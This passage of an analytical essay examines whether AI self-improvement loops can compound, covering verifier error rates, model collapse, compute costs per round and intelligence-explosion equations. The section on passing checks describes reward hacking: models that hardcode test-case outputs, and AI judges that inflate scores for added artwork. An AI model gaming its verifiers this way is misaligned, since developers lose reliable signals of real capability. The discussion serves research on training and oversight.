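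A model can also grade its own work. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes asking a model several times whether a solution is correct and keeping the solution only if a large enough share of the verdicts agree. On a set of logic puzzles, a small Google model judged better than chance, and its accuracy rose with the required share. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) found that asking the model whether each solution was correct, then training on the ones it approved, raised scores by an average of 4.9 points. A longer check in several stages raised them further.

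Asking the model to judge the same solution repeatedly removes only the errors that vary between judgments. If the model misunderstands a concept, it may approve a wrong solution every time.

### How many of the kept answers are right

The quality of the training material depends on three numbers. Let p be the model's success rate, t the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Out of 1,000 answers, 1,000p are right and the verifier keeps 1,000pt of them. It also keeps 1,000(1 − p)f of the wrong ones. The share of right answers among those it keeps is therefore

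pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and the model succeeds on 20% of 1,000 attempts, the verifier keeps 190 right answers and 40 wrong ones, so 83% of the training material is right. On harder problems, where the model succeeds on 2% of 1,000 attempts, the verifier keeps 19 right answers and 49 wrong ones, so only 28% is right.

| Model's success rate | Right answers among those kept, f = 5% | Right answers among those kept, f = 0.1% |
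|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 20% | 83% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 68% | 99% |
| 2% | 28% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 49% |

When the verifier accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by t/f, which is 19 in this example. That is enough to make most accepted answers correct when the odds start at 1 to 4, but not when they start at 1 to 49. To keep 83% of accepted answers correct on the harder problems, the verifier would have to accept only about 0.4% of wrong answers, down from 5%.

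This matters for a loop that is supposed to run for many rounds. As the model masters easier problems, the developer has to move to harder ones, and most of the answers accepted by a verifier that worked well in early rounds may then be wrong. Successful training raises p on problems of a given difficulty, which makes the same verifier more useful there. But wrong answers to hard problems may also be harder to recognise, which would raise f when it needs to fall.

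### What a wrong acceptance costs

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the verifier's errors matter. In one experiment, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had to write complete video games from one-paragraph descriptions. A strict check started each game in its engine and accepted it only if it launched without errors. A lenient check only opened and closed the project.

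Of the 888 games the model wrote at the start, 73 passed the strict check and 887 passed the lenient one. The lenient check accepted nearly every game that failed the strict one, so t/f was almost exactly 1 and the lenient check barely separated working games from broken ones.

The researchers then trained the model for three rounds on the games that passed the strict check, and tested it on types of games it had never trained on. The share of its games that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, then 30.9%, then 42.2%. When they repeated the first round with the same number of games but used the lenient check, the share was 8.6%, about the same as before training.

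A second experiment tested training on fixed mixtures of correct and incorrect solutions to programming problems. Training on 1,300 correct solutions raised the model's score by 7.39 points. The gain was 3.59 points when half the solutions were correct and 1.89 when a quarter were. It was close to proportional to the share of correct solutions, which is what the formula gives. The gain from this kind of training therefore shrinks gradually as the verifier gets worse. A 28% share would bring roughly 28% of the possible gain, at least on problems like these.

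Wrongly rejecting good answers did much less harm. Zhou and colleagues hid three quarters of the right solutions to every problem and filled the training set with other right solutions. The model's score changed by only 0.03 points. Making a quarter of the solutions wrong lowered it by 1.58 points. A developer can therefore use a very strict verifier, as long as it still accepts some answers to each problem. If it rejects every answer to some kinds of problem, the model has no examples of those to learn from.

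The result differs for reinforcement learning, which penalises rejected answers. When the researchers used GRPO and marked a quarter of right answers as wrong, the model's attempts were right 60.8% of the time, compared with 69.6% under accurate marking. So a strict verifier is safe when the developer leaves rejected answers out of the training data, but it can reduce accuracy when training penalises them.

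More inference compute did not make up for a poor check either. With a strict test, writing four times as many solutions per problem raised the score by a further 1.62 points. With a test that accepted partly working programs, the same extra computation had no measurable effect. For Ord's argument, this means a company cannot get a better round just by running the model for longer, because it also needs a way to recognise the better answers.

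### What happens without filtering

Unfiltered training can do harm, even though the average in the proof above is zero, because a real training set is a finite sample that can miss rare patterns while keeping common ones. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 texts that a model writes. A sample of 10,000 texts has a 37% chance of missing it. If the next model learns only from a sample that misses the fact, it may never write it, and then no later model can learn it either.

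In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that language models degrade when each is trained on the previous one's output, an effect they called *model collapse*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to write a replacement training set, fine-tuned the next model on that set, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each generation, the models degraded only slightly.

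In another 2024 paper, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed that this result depended heavily on discarding the old data, although news reports often took it to mean that AI-written text would ruin future models. In a simple statistical model, the error grew steadily with every generation if new data replaced the old, but never exceeded about 1.64 times its first value if new data was added to the old, however many generations followed. Other research that year found that selecting the synthetic data, even with an imperfect verifier, could also prevent the decline.

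Zhou and colleagues used both safeguards in their game experiment. In every round, they trained a fresh copy of the original model on the same 111 reference games plus the new games that had passed the check. Replacing 67 new games with 67 duplicates of reference games lowered the clean-launch rate from 8.8% to 5.6%, so the reference games alone do not explain the improvement. Model collapse is therefore a danger for a carelessly designed loop, but it does not mean that every loop must fail.

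### Apple's method without a verifier

The strongest challenge to the idea that a round needs a verifier comes from Zhang and colleagues at Apple, who had models write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, then fine-tuned each model on its own remaining solutions without checking whether they were correct. This method, *Simple Self-Distillation*, raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on LiveCodeBench, a test of 131 programming problems, from 42.4% to 55.3%. The other five models improved by 2.1 to 7.5 points.

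The method avoids the zero average by changing how the model writes its training text. A higher *temperature* makes unlikely tokens more probable, and *truncation* then removes all but the most likely ones. The model therefore learns from a modified version of its own probabilities.

This helps because code contains two kinds of position, which Zhang and colleagues call locks and forks. At a lock, such as the value after "if n ==", only one token is right, and choosing another could break the program. At a fork, such as the first line of a function, several tokens could lead to a good solution. Training removed the unlikely tokens at locks but left several likely ones at forks. In the researchers' toy example, the probability of the right token at a lock rose from 75% to 94.8%. A model sampling directly from those probabilities would get three such locks right 85% of the time instead of 42%.

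Adjusting the original model's temperature brought its score only to 43.5%, because one setting has to work for both locks and forks. The training method still worked when the training text was mostly useless. In one run, about 62% of the answers contained no extractable code and many turned into gibberish partway through, yet the score rose to 48.1%. Most of the gain therefore cannot have come from training on correct programs.

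The improvement came from making better use of what the model already knew. The share of hard problems that the 30-billion-parameter model solved at least once in five attempts rose from 31.1% to 54.1%, so the method did more than make a few common answers more frequent. But it cannot detect when a common answer is wrong. At the starting point of the toy example, the most likely token led to failure, and training raised that token's probability from 32.9% to 40.6%.

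Zhang and colleagues report gains from a single round, starting from a fixed model. A second round would probably gain less, since the first has already removed many of the unlikely tokens. The thinking version of the same 30-billion-parameter model, which started at 66.1%, gained only 2.1 points. Simple Self-Distillation shows that one useful round is possible without a verifier, but it gives little reason to expect gains to continue over many rounds.

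### Passing the check without doing the task

A loop can also fail because the model learns to satisfy the verifier without doing what its developer wanted, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Suppose that in 1,000 attempts at a hard programming problem, a model solves it once and ten times writes a program that merely recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. All eleven programs pass, so ten of the eleven answers kept for training are tricks. Training on them makes the trick more common in the next round. So f in the formula does not stay fixed, because training selects for the wrong answers that the verifier accepts.

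AI judges are especially easy to exploit. Zhou and colleagues used a game-writing benchmark whose official judge is a version of GPT-5.5 that looks at the running game. When the researchers replaced coloured rectangles with real artwork and left the code unchanged, the judge's art score rose to 1.8 times its previous level. Randomly chosen artwork raised it just as much. A model trained on this judge's scores could learn to add pictures instead of improving the game.

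Zhou and colleagues' strict launch check is much harder to exploit, but a game can launch without being what someone asked for. They had a separate judge, which played no part in training, count the games that both launched and matched their descriptions. These rose from 5 to 14.4 per 100 attempts over the three rounds, while the number that launched rose faster, from 8.8 to 42.2. So the loop made the model better at the real task, but the proportion of launching games that matched their descriptions fell from about 57% to 34%. The check didn't test whether games matched their descriptions, so this is probably not deliberate cheating. Still, the launch rate, which the loop was improving, increasingly overstated how good the games were.

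Checking mathematics solutions against an answer key has a similar weakness. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) points out that a solution can reach the correct final answer despite mistakes in its reasoning, because the mistakes cancelled out or the model later repaired them. Training on such a solution teaches the mistakes as well.

Some users think current commercial models show the effects of repeated training against an imperfect judge. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what its user wants. He also finds it very good at pursuing what an AI grader would reward. This is one person's impression and does not establish how OpenAI trained the model, but it is what one would expect from many rounds of such training.

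### Mathematics, code and research

Formal mathematics comes closest to the conditions AlphaGo Zero had. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program then checks every step. A wrong proof of the stated theorem has practically no chance of passing, so nearly all the kept answers are correct, even when the model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts. The program cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

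But most mathematics is still written in ordinary language. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer could check. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error.

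If the 372 problems count as successes, the model succeeded on about 9% of those it tried. At that rate, the verifier in the earlier example, which accepts 5% of wrong answers, would produce training material that was only 65% correct. A proof checker would produce less material, but almost all of it would be correct. OpenAI could in principle train a later model on only the checked papers with almost no loss on the kinds of problem they cover, but this training would not help with branches of mathematics that are hard to express in Lean.

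Problems with a known final answer are nearly as easy to check. Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, cites a new test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics that would each take a leading specialist up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra, working with software tools, got 98% of the final answers right for under $3 per problem. Unlike test-writers, though, working physicists often cannot choose questions with definite answers.

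Software tests are a weaker check than proofs, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. But tests run automatically, need few resources, and can be made stricter. Experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that making them stricter is worth the effort. Their strict and partial tests used the same amount of computation, but a first round with the strict tests gained 5.15 points, compared with 2.11 for the partial tests.

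The quality of a research proposal is much harder to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed clearly. Even so, Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would prefer the higher-scored proposal only 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

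With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten points either way. One reader of the *TASTE* post also doubted that the test gave either side enough resources to form a considered opinion. But newer models have not closed the gap. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two of them scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

If one proposal in five is good, and a judge accepts 60% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones, only 27% of the proposals kept for training will be good. A judge with rates of 77% and 23%, modelled on the human figure, would reach 46%. Replacing the model with an expert would therefore help, but more than half of the training material would still be bad. The experts' 77% measures how often they agree with one another, and nobody knows how often they are right about which research will succeed.

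In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI-written proposals with papers that researchers later published, without knowing which were which. The AI proposals were closest to the papers in presentation and furthest behind in expected success. Presentation would also be the easiest quality for an AI judge to reward.

### Whether gains carry over to other fields

If the loop works only where answers are easy to check, its importance depends on whether its gains spread beyond those areas. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the wider economy. They accept that the line is less clear in reality, and that a narrow acceleration might also include much of mathematics and programming.

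Their model is built from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Algorithmic efficiency means how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of ability. Progress in efficiency keeps speeding up, without more people or hardware, if

s + n × m > 1

Here s is the elasticity of the pace of improvement with respect to the efficiency already achieved, m is the elasticity of narrow capability with respect to efficiency, and n is the elasticity of the pace of improvement with respect to narrow capability. None of these terms involves broad capability, so AI could get better at improving AI at an accelerating rate without a similar acceleration in medicine or law.

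Broad capability will also accelerate only if the effect of efficiency gains on it does not weaken too much. If s is 0.3 and n × m is 0.8, their sum is 1.1, so efficiency accelerates. But if each 1% rise in efficiency also weakens its effect on broad capability by 0.2%, the total for broad capability is only 0.9, and broad capability keeps growing but ever more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that one reason the effect might weaken is a shortage of suitable data in practical fields.

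Even the narrow acceleration could be short, because some parts of AI research are easier to check than others. An engineer can quickly measure whether a change makes a model run faster, but needs expensive training runs to find out whether a new design is better. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, overall efficiency would only double, and the other process would then determine the pace. Cunningham and colleagues call such a brief acceleration a "growth spurt".

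There is little direct evidence that gains in one subject spread to others. The experiments by Zhong and colleagues showed that training on mathematics can make a small model worse at medical questions. Apple's method had little effect outside competitive programming on the two 30-billion-parameter models, but it lowered the scores of the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 61.3% to 55.0% on a mathematics contest and from 47.5% to 31.7% on a test of command-line programming. These results do not rule out gains spreading in much larger models that train on many kinds of problem at once.

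Commercial models have improved in many fields at once. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* reports that scores on 99 medicinal chemistry problems rose from 58.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 84.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra. That gain could come from spillover or from direct practice, because OpenAI may have trained the newer model on chemistry. The problems also have measured answers, so this kind of chemistry may itself be checkable.

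The results on *TASTE* are better evidence that spillover has limits. Baig and colleagues note that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models at general tasks that require independent work. If skill at checkable work carried over easily to research judgement, these models should have done better, though a test of 92 pairs is too small to be conclusive.

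A government could have to act quickly even if the gains never spread beyond tasks whose results can be checked. Breaking into a computer system is one such task, because the attack either works or fails, and a developer can run it safely against a copy. A loop confined to these tasks could therefore give a model dangerous abilities while it remained mediocre at the work most people would judge it by.

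## How much computing power each round needs

Even where answers are easy to check, a developer needs chips in each round to sample attempts, check them, and train on the ones it keeps. Developers and lawmakers usually count this computation in arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per active parameter for every token it reads or writes. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for any one token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token, because the computer must also work out how each weight should change.

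Suppose a developer has one million problems and samples 64 attempts at each, every attempt is 20,000 tokens long, and the model has 100 billion active parameters. These inputs are illustrative, since the leading companies do not publish theirs. Sampling then takes

1,000,000 × 64 × 20,000 × 2 × 100,000,000,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²³ operations

About 39 such rounds would use 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training compute above which the EU's AI Act places extra duties on a developer. The model would write 1.28 trillion tokens in each round, about an eighth of Ord's rough figure for the text used to train a GPT-4-class model.

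The other two steps can cost almost nothing or more than the sampling, depending on the method:

| Step | Operations per round |
|---|---|
| Sampling 64 attempts per problem | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| Checking against an answer key | negligible |
| Checking by a model of the same size that reads each attempt once | 2.6 × 10²³ |
| Training on four correct attempts per problem | 0.5 × 10²³ |
| Training on all 64 attempts | 7.7 × 10²³ |

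About 33 rounds can be run with 10²⁵ operations if attempts are checked against an answer key and the model is fine-tuned on four correct ones. Using reinforcement learning on every attempt instead reduces this to about 10 rounds, and also using a model as judge reduces it to about 8.

Denain and Wu (2026) give figures for converting operations into dollars in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article for the research group Epoch AI. They assume an Nvidia H800 chip with a peak speed of just under 10¹⁵ operations per second and a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per hour. Reinforcement learning runs at a small fraction of peak speed because generating text token by token leaves much of the chip idle. At 10% of peak, sampling for the example round takes about 720,000 chip-hours and costs $1.1 million to $2.2 million. Denain and Wu give the usual range as 5%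 to 20% of peak in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. At 1%, the round would cost ten times as much as at 10%.

A leading company could easily afford that. Even 1,160 such rounds, the number in AlphaGo Zero's longer run, would cost about $1.3 billion to $2.5 billion for sampling at 10% of peak. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. The cost of each round is therefore unlikely to stop the loop at a company that size, unless it rises steeply from round to round.

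### Why later rounds could cost more or less

Harder problems need more attempts. If a model's success rate per attempt falls from 10% to 0.1%, it needs about 1,700 attempts instead of 16 for the same chance of at least one success. Harder problems usually need longer attempts too, and doubling an attempt's length at least doubles the computing power it needs. If each new model needs more parameters than the last, as Ord feared, sampling, training and any checking by the model itself will all need more computing power.

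Training can also make extra attempts less useful. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics and compared the strategies it used before and after. In 16 attempts at a question, the original model used 3.24 different strategies on average and the trained model used 2.66. Still, 12.7% of the trained model's answers followed a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts. The most common pattern in their tests was the one Yue and colleagues had found, in which the trained model did better than the original with one attempt but worse with many (here 1,024). A developer who relies on many attempts to find rare solutions may therefore need even more attempts after training.

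Small changes in computing power from one round to the next have a large effect over many rounds. If each round in the example needed twice as many operations as the one before, 10²⁵ operations would cover the sampling for 5 rounds instead of 39. If the number needed rose by 10% each round, they would cover 16. If it fell by 10% each round, the total would never exceed ten times the first round's, however many rounds were run.

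The computing power each round needs could fall for several reasons. On-policy self-distillation needs far less generated text than GRPO, as little as 1/125 as much per problem in experiments by Zhao and colleagues. A developer can also skip problems the model always solves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, reduced idle time by having some chips generate attempts continuously while others trained on them and sent each update straight back. OpenAI attributes part of GPT-5.6's efficiency to better caching and to software that gets more output from the same hardware, and says the model made several of these improvements autonomously.

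### How much of the gain still depends on long answers

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) estimates how much of the benefit of reasoning training comes from longer answers, which a company still has to pay for each time the model is used.

Ord compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason for a chosen length of time, with the earlier model that Ord assumed it was trained from. On a graph of accuracy against answer length, with length on a logarithmic scale, the reasoning model's scores formed a nearly straight line, and the earlier model fell slightly below it. That gap measures how much training helped when both models wrote equally long answers. The rest of the improvement came from writing longer answers.

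| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (contest mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (contest mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the earlier model's, so each took about 30 times as much computing power to generate.

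This evidence comes from a single pair of models, both now old, and Ord acknowledges that a straight line cannot be right near 100% accuracy. Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier attributed only about half of the gain to longer reasoning. But they measured the effect of training alone by testing the reasoning model with its thinking mode off, even though it still wrote answers about twice as long as the earlier model's.

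Reasoning training had mostly taught the model to make good use of amplification, and had distilled little of the benefit into short answers. Distillation could still work, since Anthropic may not have been trying to shorten the answers. But impressive results from reinforcement learning are only weak evidence that the distillation half of the loop works. If a better model gets its advantage by writing 30 times as much, sampling from it in later rounds also takes 30 times as much computing power.

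In a reply to Ord, a researcher at Epoch AI argued that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls quickly, so the burden may not last. For example, OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that Luna, the cheapest model in the family, nearly matched the previous model's best performance on computer-use and web-research tests at less than half the estimated cost. OpenAI does not say whether distillation was responsible.

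### What more reinforcement learning buys

Using OpenAI's published results for reasoning models, Ord found in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that 100 times more inference compute improved scores about as much as 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning. Ord argues that companies could afford the large increases of the past because they started from very little.

Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. A developer starting from that level could increase reinforcement learning about 27-fold before it used as much compute as pre-training. A 10,000-fold increase would take 375 times the pre-training compute. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI calls the data behind the 10,000-fold estimate thin, so the exact figure is doubtful.

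Khatri and colleagues ran experiments of their own, using more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model that learned mathematics. They found that the score followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

R is the score after C units of compute, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model makes two thirds of its possible gain by twice C_mid and 91% by ten times C_mid. In their largest run, the researchers fitted the curve to scores from the first 50,000 chip-hours and correctly predicted the scores over the next 50,000.

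The ceiling depends partly on engineering. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the last layer of the network, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Most other changes they tried had more effect on how quickly the model approached the ceiling than on how high the ceiling was. A plateau can therefore come from a fault in the training method, and a company that fixes the fault can start improving its model again.

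The curve also describes only one model trained on one set of problems. To move to a higher curve, each round of Ord's loop would need harder problems, a better method or a better starting model. According to *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), a model's performance after reinforcement learning depends closely on how well it predicted text at the end of pre-training. If that holds for much larger models, a company may need new pre-training runs to keep the loop going, which would make it slower and more expensive.

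Larger models also generally learned more than smaller ones from the same compute, according to *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025). The advantage shrank at the top of the range, where a 32-billion-parameter model at first did better than a 72-billion-parameter one because it could complete more training steps with the same compute. Cheng and colleagues found that the reliability of forecasts from these curves varied with the training problems and the subject of the test, so forecasts from any of them need care outside the subject that produced them.

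### Computing power for experiments

Discovering the method that the loop repeats also takes computing power. Researchers test many ideas on smaller training runs, most of which never contribute to a finished model. Cunningham and colleagues call the computing power used for these runs *experimental compute* and treat it as a separate input to AI research, alongside human labour and the computation that runs AI assistants.

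The work by Khatri and colleagues is a small example, since their longest run used only about a quarter of the total chip-hours. They needed some large runs because some methods that did better with little compute did worse with a lot. A loop that repeats one proven method needs few experiments until progress levels off. The developer then has to find out why, and even unlimited ideas from AI systems will help only as far as the developer can test them.

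In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether labour can replace compute in AI research. For example, a laboratory with enough chips for ten large experiments a year might double its number of researchers by adding either people or AI systems. If the extra researchers can choose better experiments, or learn as much from smaller ones, progress speeds up without new chips. But if every idea needs a large test, the laboratory can still test only ten ideas a year.

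Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, companies that want to keep their costs down respond by using about σ% more compute per employee. When σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one holds back progress. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the equation

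ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Yearly data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 (27 observations) give an elasticity of substitution between labour and compute of σ = 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes.

But researchers would learn little about the models of 2024 from a test that was large in 2016. Whitfill and Wu therefore built another model, which counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the latest models. This model put the elasticity, σ, at −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

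The same history can suggest that compute can or cannot replace labour, depending on which price is measured. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, as they would if it could replace labour. But the latest models grew so fast that an experiment of their size became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they could not do without such experiments.

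The data cannot settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments the same every year, and the estimate of −0.10 depends on that number. They warn that the assumption could be badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile, since it fell to 0.89, just low enough to suggest that labour and compute are complements, when they calculated the price of compute another way. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, described the findings as inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

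### How laboratories divide their computing power

The best public estimates suggest that companies use most of their research compute for work other than the final training of released models. Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute at about $5 billion for research and development and another $1.8 billion for serving customers. It took these totals from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed to investors. It then estimated the cost of each released model's final training run from the model's likely size or from the chips and time involved. By these estimates, the final runs cost about $500 million in total, or 10% of the research and development spending.

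Denain and Wu found similar proportions at two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final training runs accounted for 12.3% of spending on research and development compute at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. These estimates have wide margins of error. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run, so they probably account for a smaller share of computing operations than of spending.

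These figures also imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final runs, which casts doubt on the ratio of one third that Whitfill and Wu used. A wrong ratio would not distort their estimates if the true ratio stayed constant from 2014 to 2024, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The other 90% includes generating synthetic data, which Ord's loop requires. A company could sample billions of answers from an amplified model and train several unreleased successors on them, using much more compute than the final training run of the model it releases. An outsider who knew only the size of that run would miss most of the compute the company used.

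Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, about 17 times as much as two years earlier. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of about 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are uncertain enough that DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI. OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Half of what it had at the end of that year could complete the 720,000 chip-hours of sampling in the example round in less than an hour.

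More of this research compute now goes to AI systems that assist the researchers. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference, meaning models that write and run code for its staff, had grown 100-fold in six months. A rise that large means the share started at 1% or less, but OpenAI did not say where it ended. The company cautioned that such figures do not measure research progress. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any laboratory spends on this kind of inference compared with staff or experiments, and they assumed that the share was still low. These assistants use chips that could otherwise run the experiments they help design, so a company that runs many more of them may have to test fewer of their ideas.

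### How fast the supply of chips grows

According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, ships in large numbers.

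These figures may understate growth in the capacity that matters most for sampling. Writing long answers depends heavily on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips, as well as on its arithmetic speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for arithmetic. The record capacity of a single data centre has also grown faster than the overall supply, doubling every seven months since August 2024 by Epoch AI's count.

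Demand for computing power still exceeds supply in late 2026, and money may become a tighter limit. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Any spending above that cash has to come from savings, loans or new investors. Cunningham and colleagues also name electrical power and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits.

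A single company can increase its computing power for research faster than the industry does by outbidding others for chips, or by moving chips from serving customers to research. If it did neither, and its reinforcement learning compute grew 2.5-fold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take about ten years, and three months would add only about 26%. A loop that sharply raised capability within a few months would therefore have to run mostly on chips the company already had and get more improvement from each operation.

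## Whether gains compound, and how long each round takes

If a company has to run the loop on chips it already owns, its progress can speed up only if each improvement helps it to find the next. Economists describe this kind of feedback with a short equation. Let A stand for the capability of the company's best model. Then

rate of improvement in A = k × Aʳ

Here k is a constant, and the exponent r sets how strongly today's capability affects the pace of further progress. If r is 1, a model that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, so A grows by the same percentage every month. This is exponential growth, with doublings at equal intervals. If r is below 1, every doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, every doubling takes less time than the last. The exact factor from one doubling to the next is 2^(1−r), which gives these intervals in months if the first doubling takes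 six:

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | If the pattern continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 8.5 | 12 | 17 | ever slower doublings |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | one doubling every six months |
| 1.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 | 2.1 | infinitely many by month 20.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | infinitely many by month 12 |

For any r above 1, the shrinking intervals add up to a finite time, so the equation gives a date on which capability becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this a *singularity*. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to literally become infinite. Researchers use such equations for the period in which they fit, and assume that some limit applies later.

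World population once followed this pattern, with each doubling taking less time than the last. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that the population took 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and that the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. But the growth rate peaked in the 1960s and has fallen since.

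### How AI researchers change the exponent

Recent estimates mostly start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 74%. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as a field advances. Because β is above zero, with a fixed number of researchers the exponent on A is always below 1, and progress slows in percentage terms.

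Now suppose that AI systems do the research, and let A measure how much research work a company gets from each chip. The workforce is then L = C × A, where C is the number of chips. Putting this into Jones's equation gives A a total exponent of

r = 1 + λ − β

Better software makes the next idea harder to find, but it also enlarges the workforce looking for it. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, so that the second effect wins. With λ = 0.8, r is 1.3 if β is 0.5 and only 0.7 if β is 1.1. (The condition of Cunningham and colleagues, s + n × m > 1, expresses the same threshold.)

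Eth and Davidson (2025) use a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* to show how software progress could slow down or speed up. A company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two researchers on the same chips. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, the company needs 2, then 6, then 18 papers. Its workforce only doubles each time, so the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and efficiency in the example becomes infinite after eight months. Progress speeds up whenever each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

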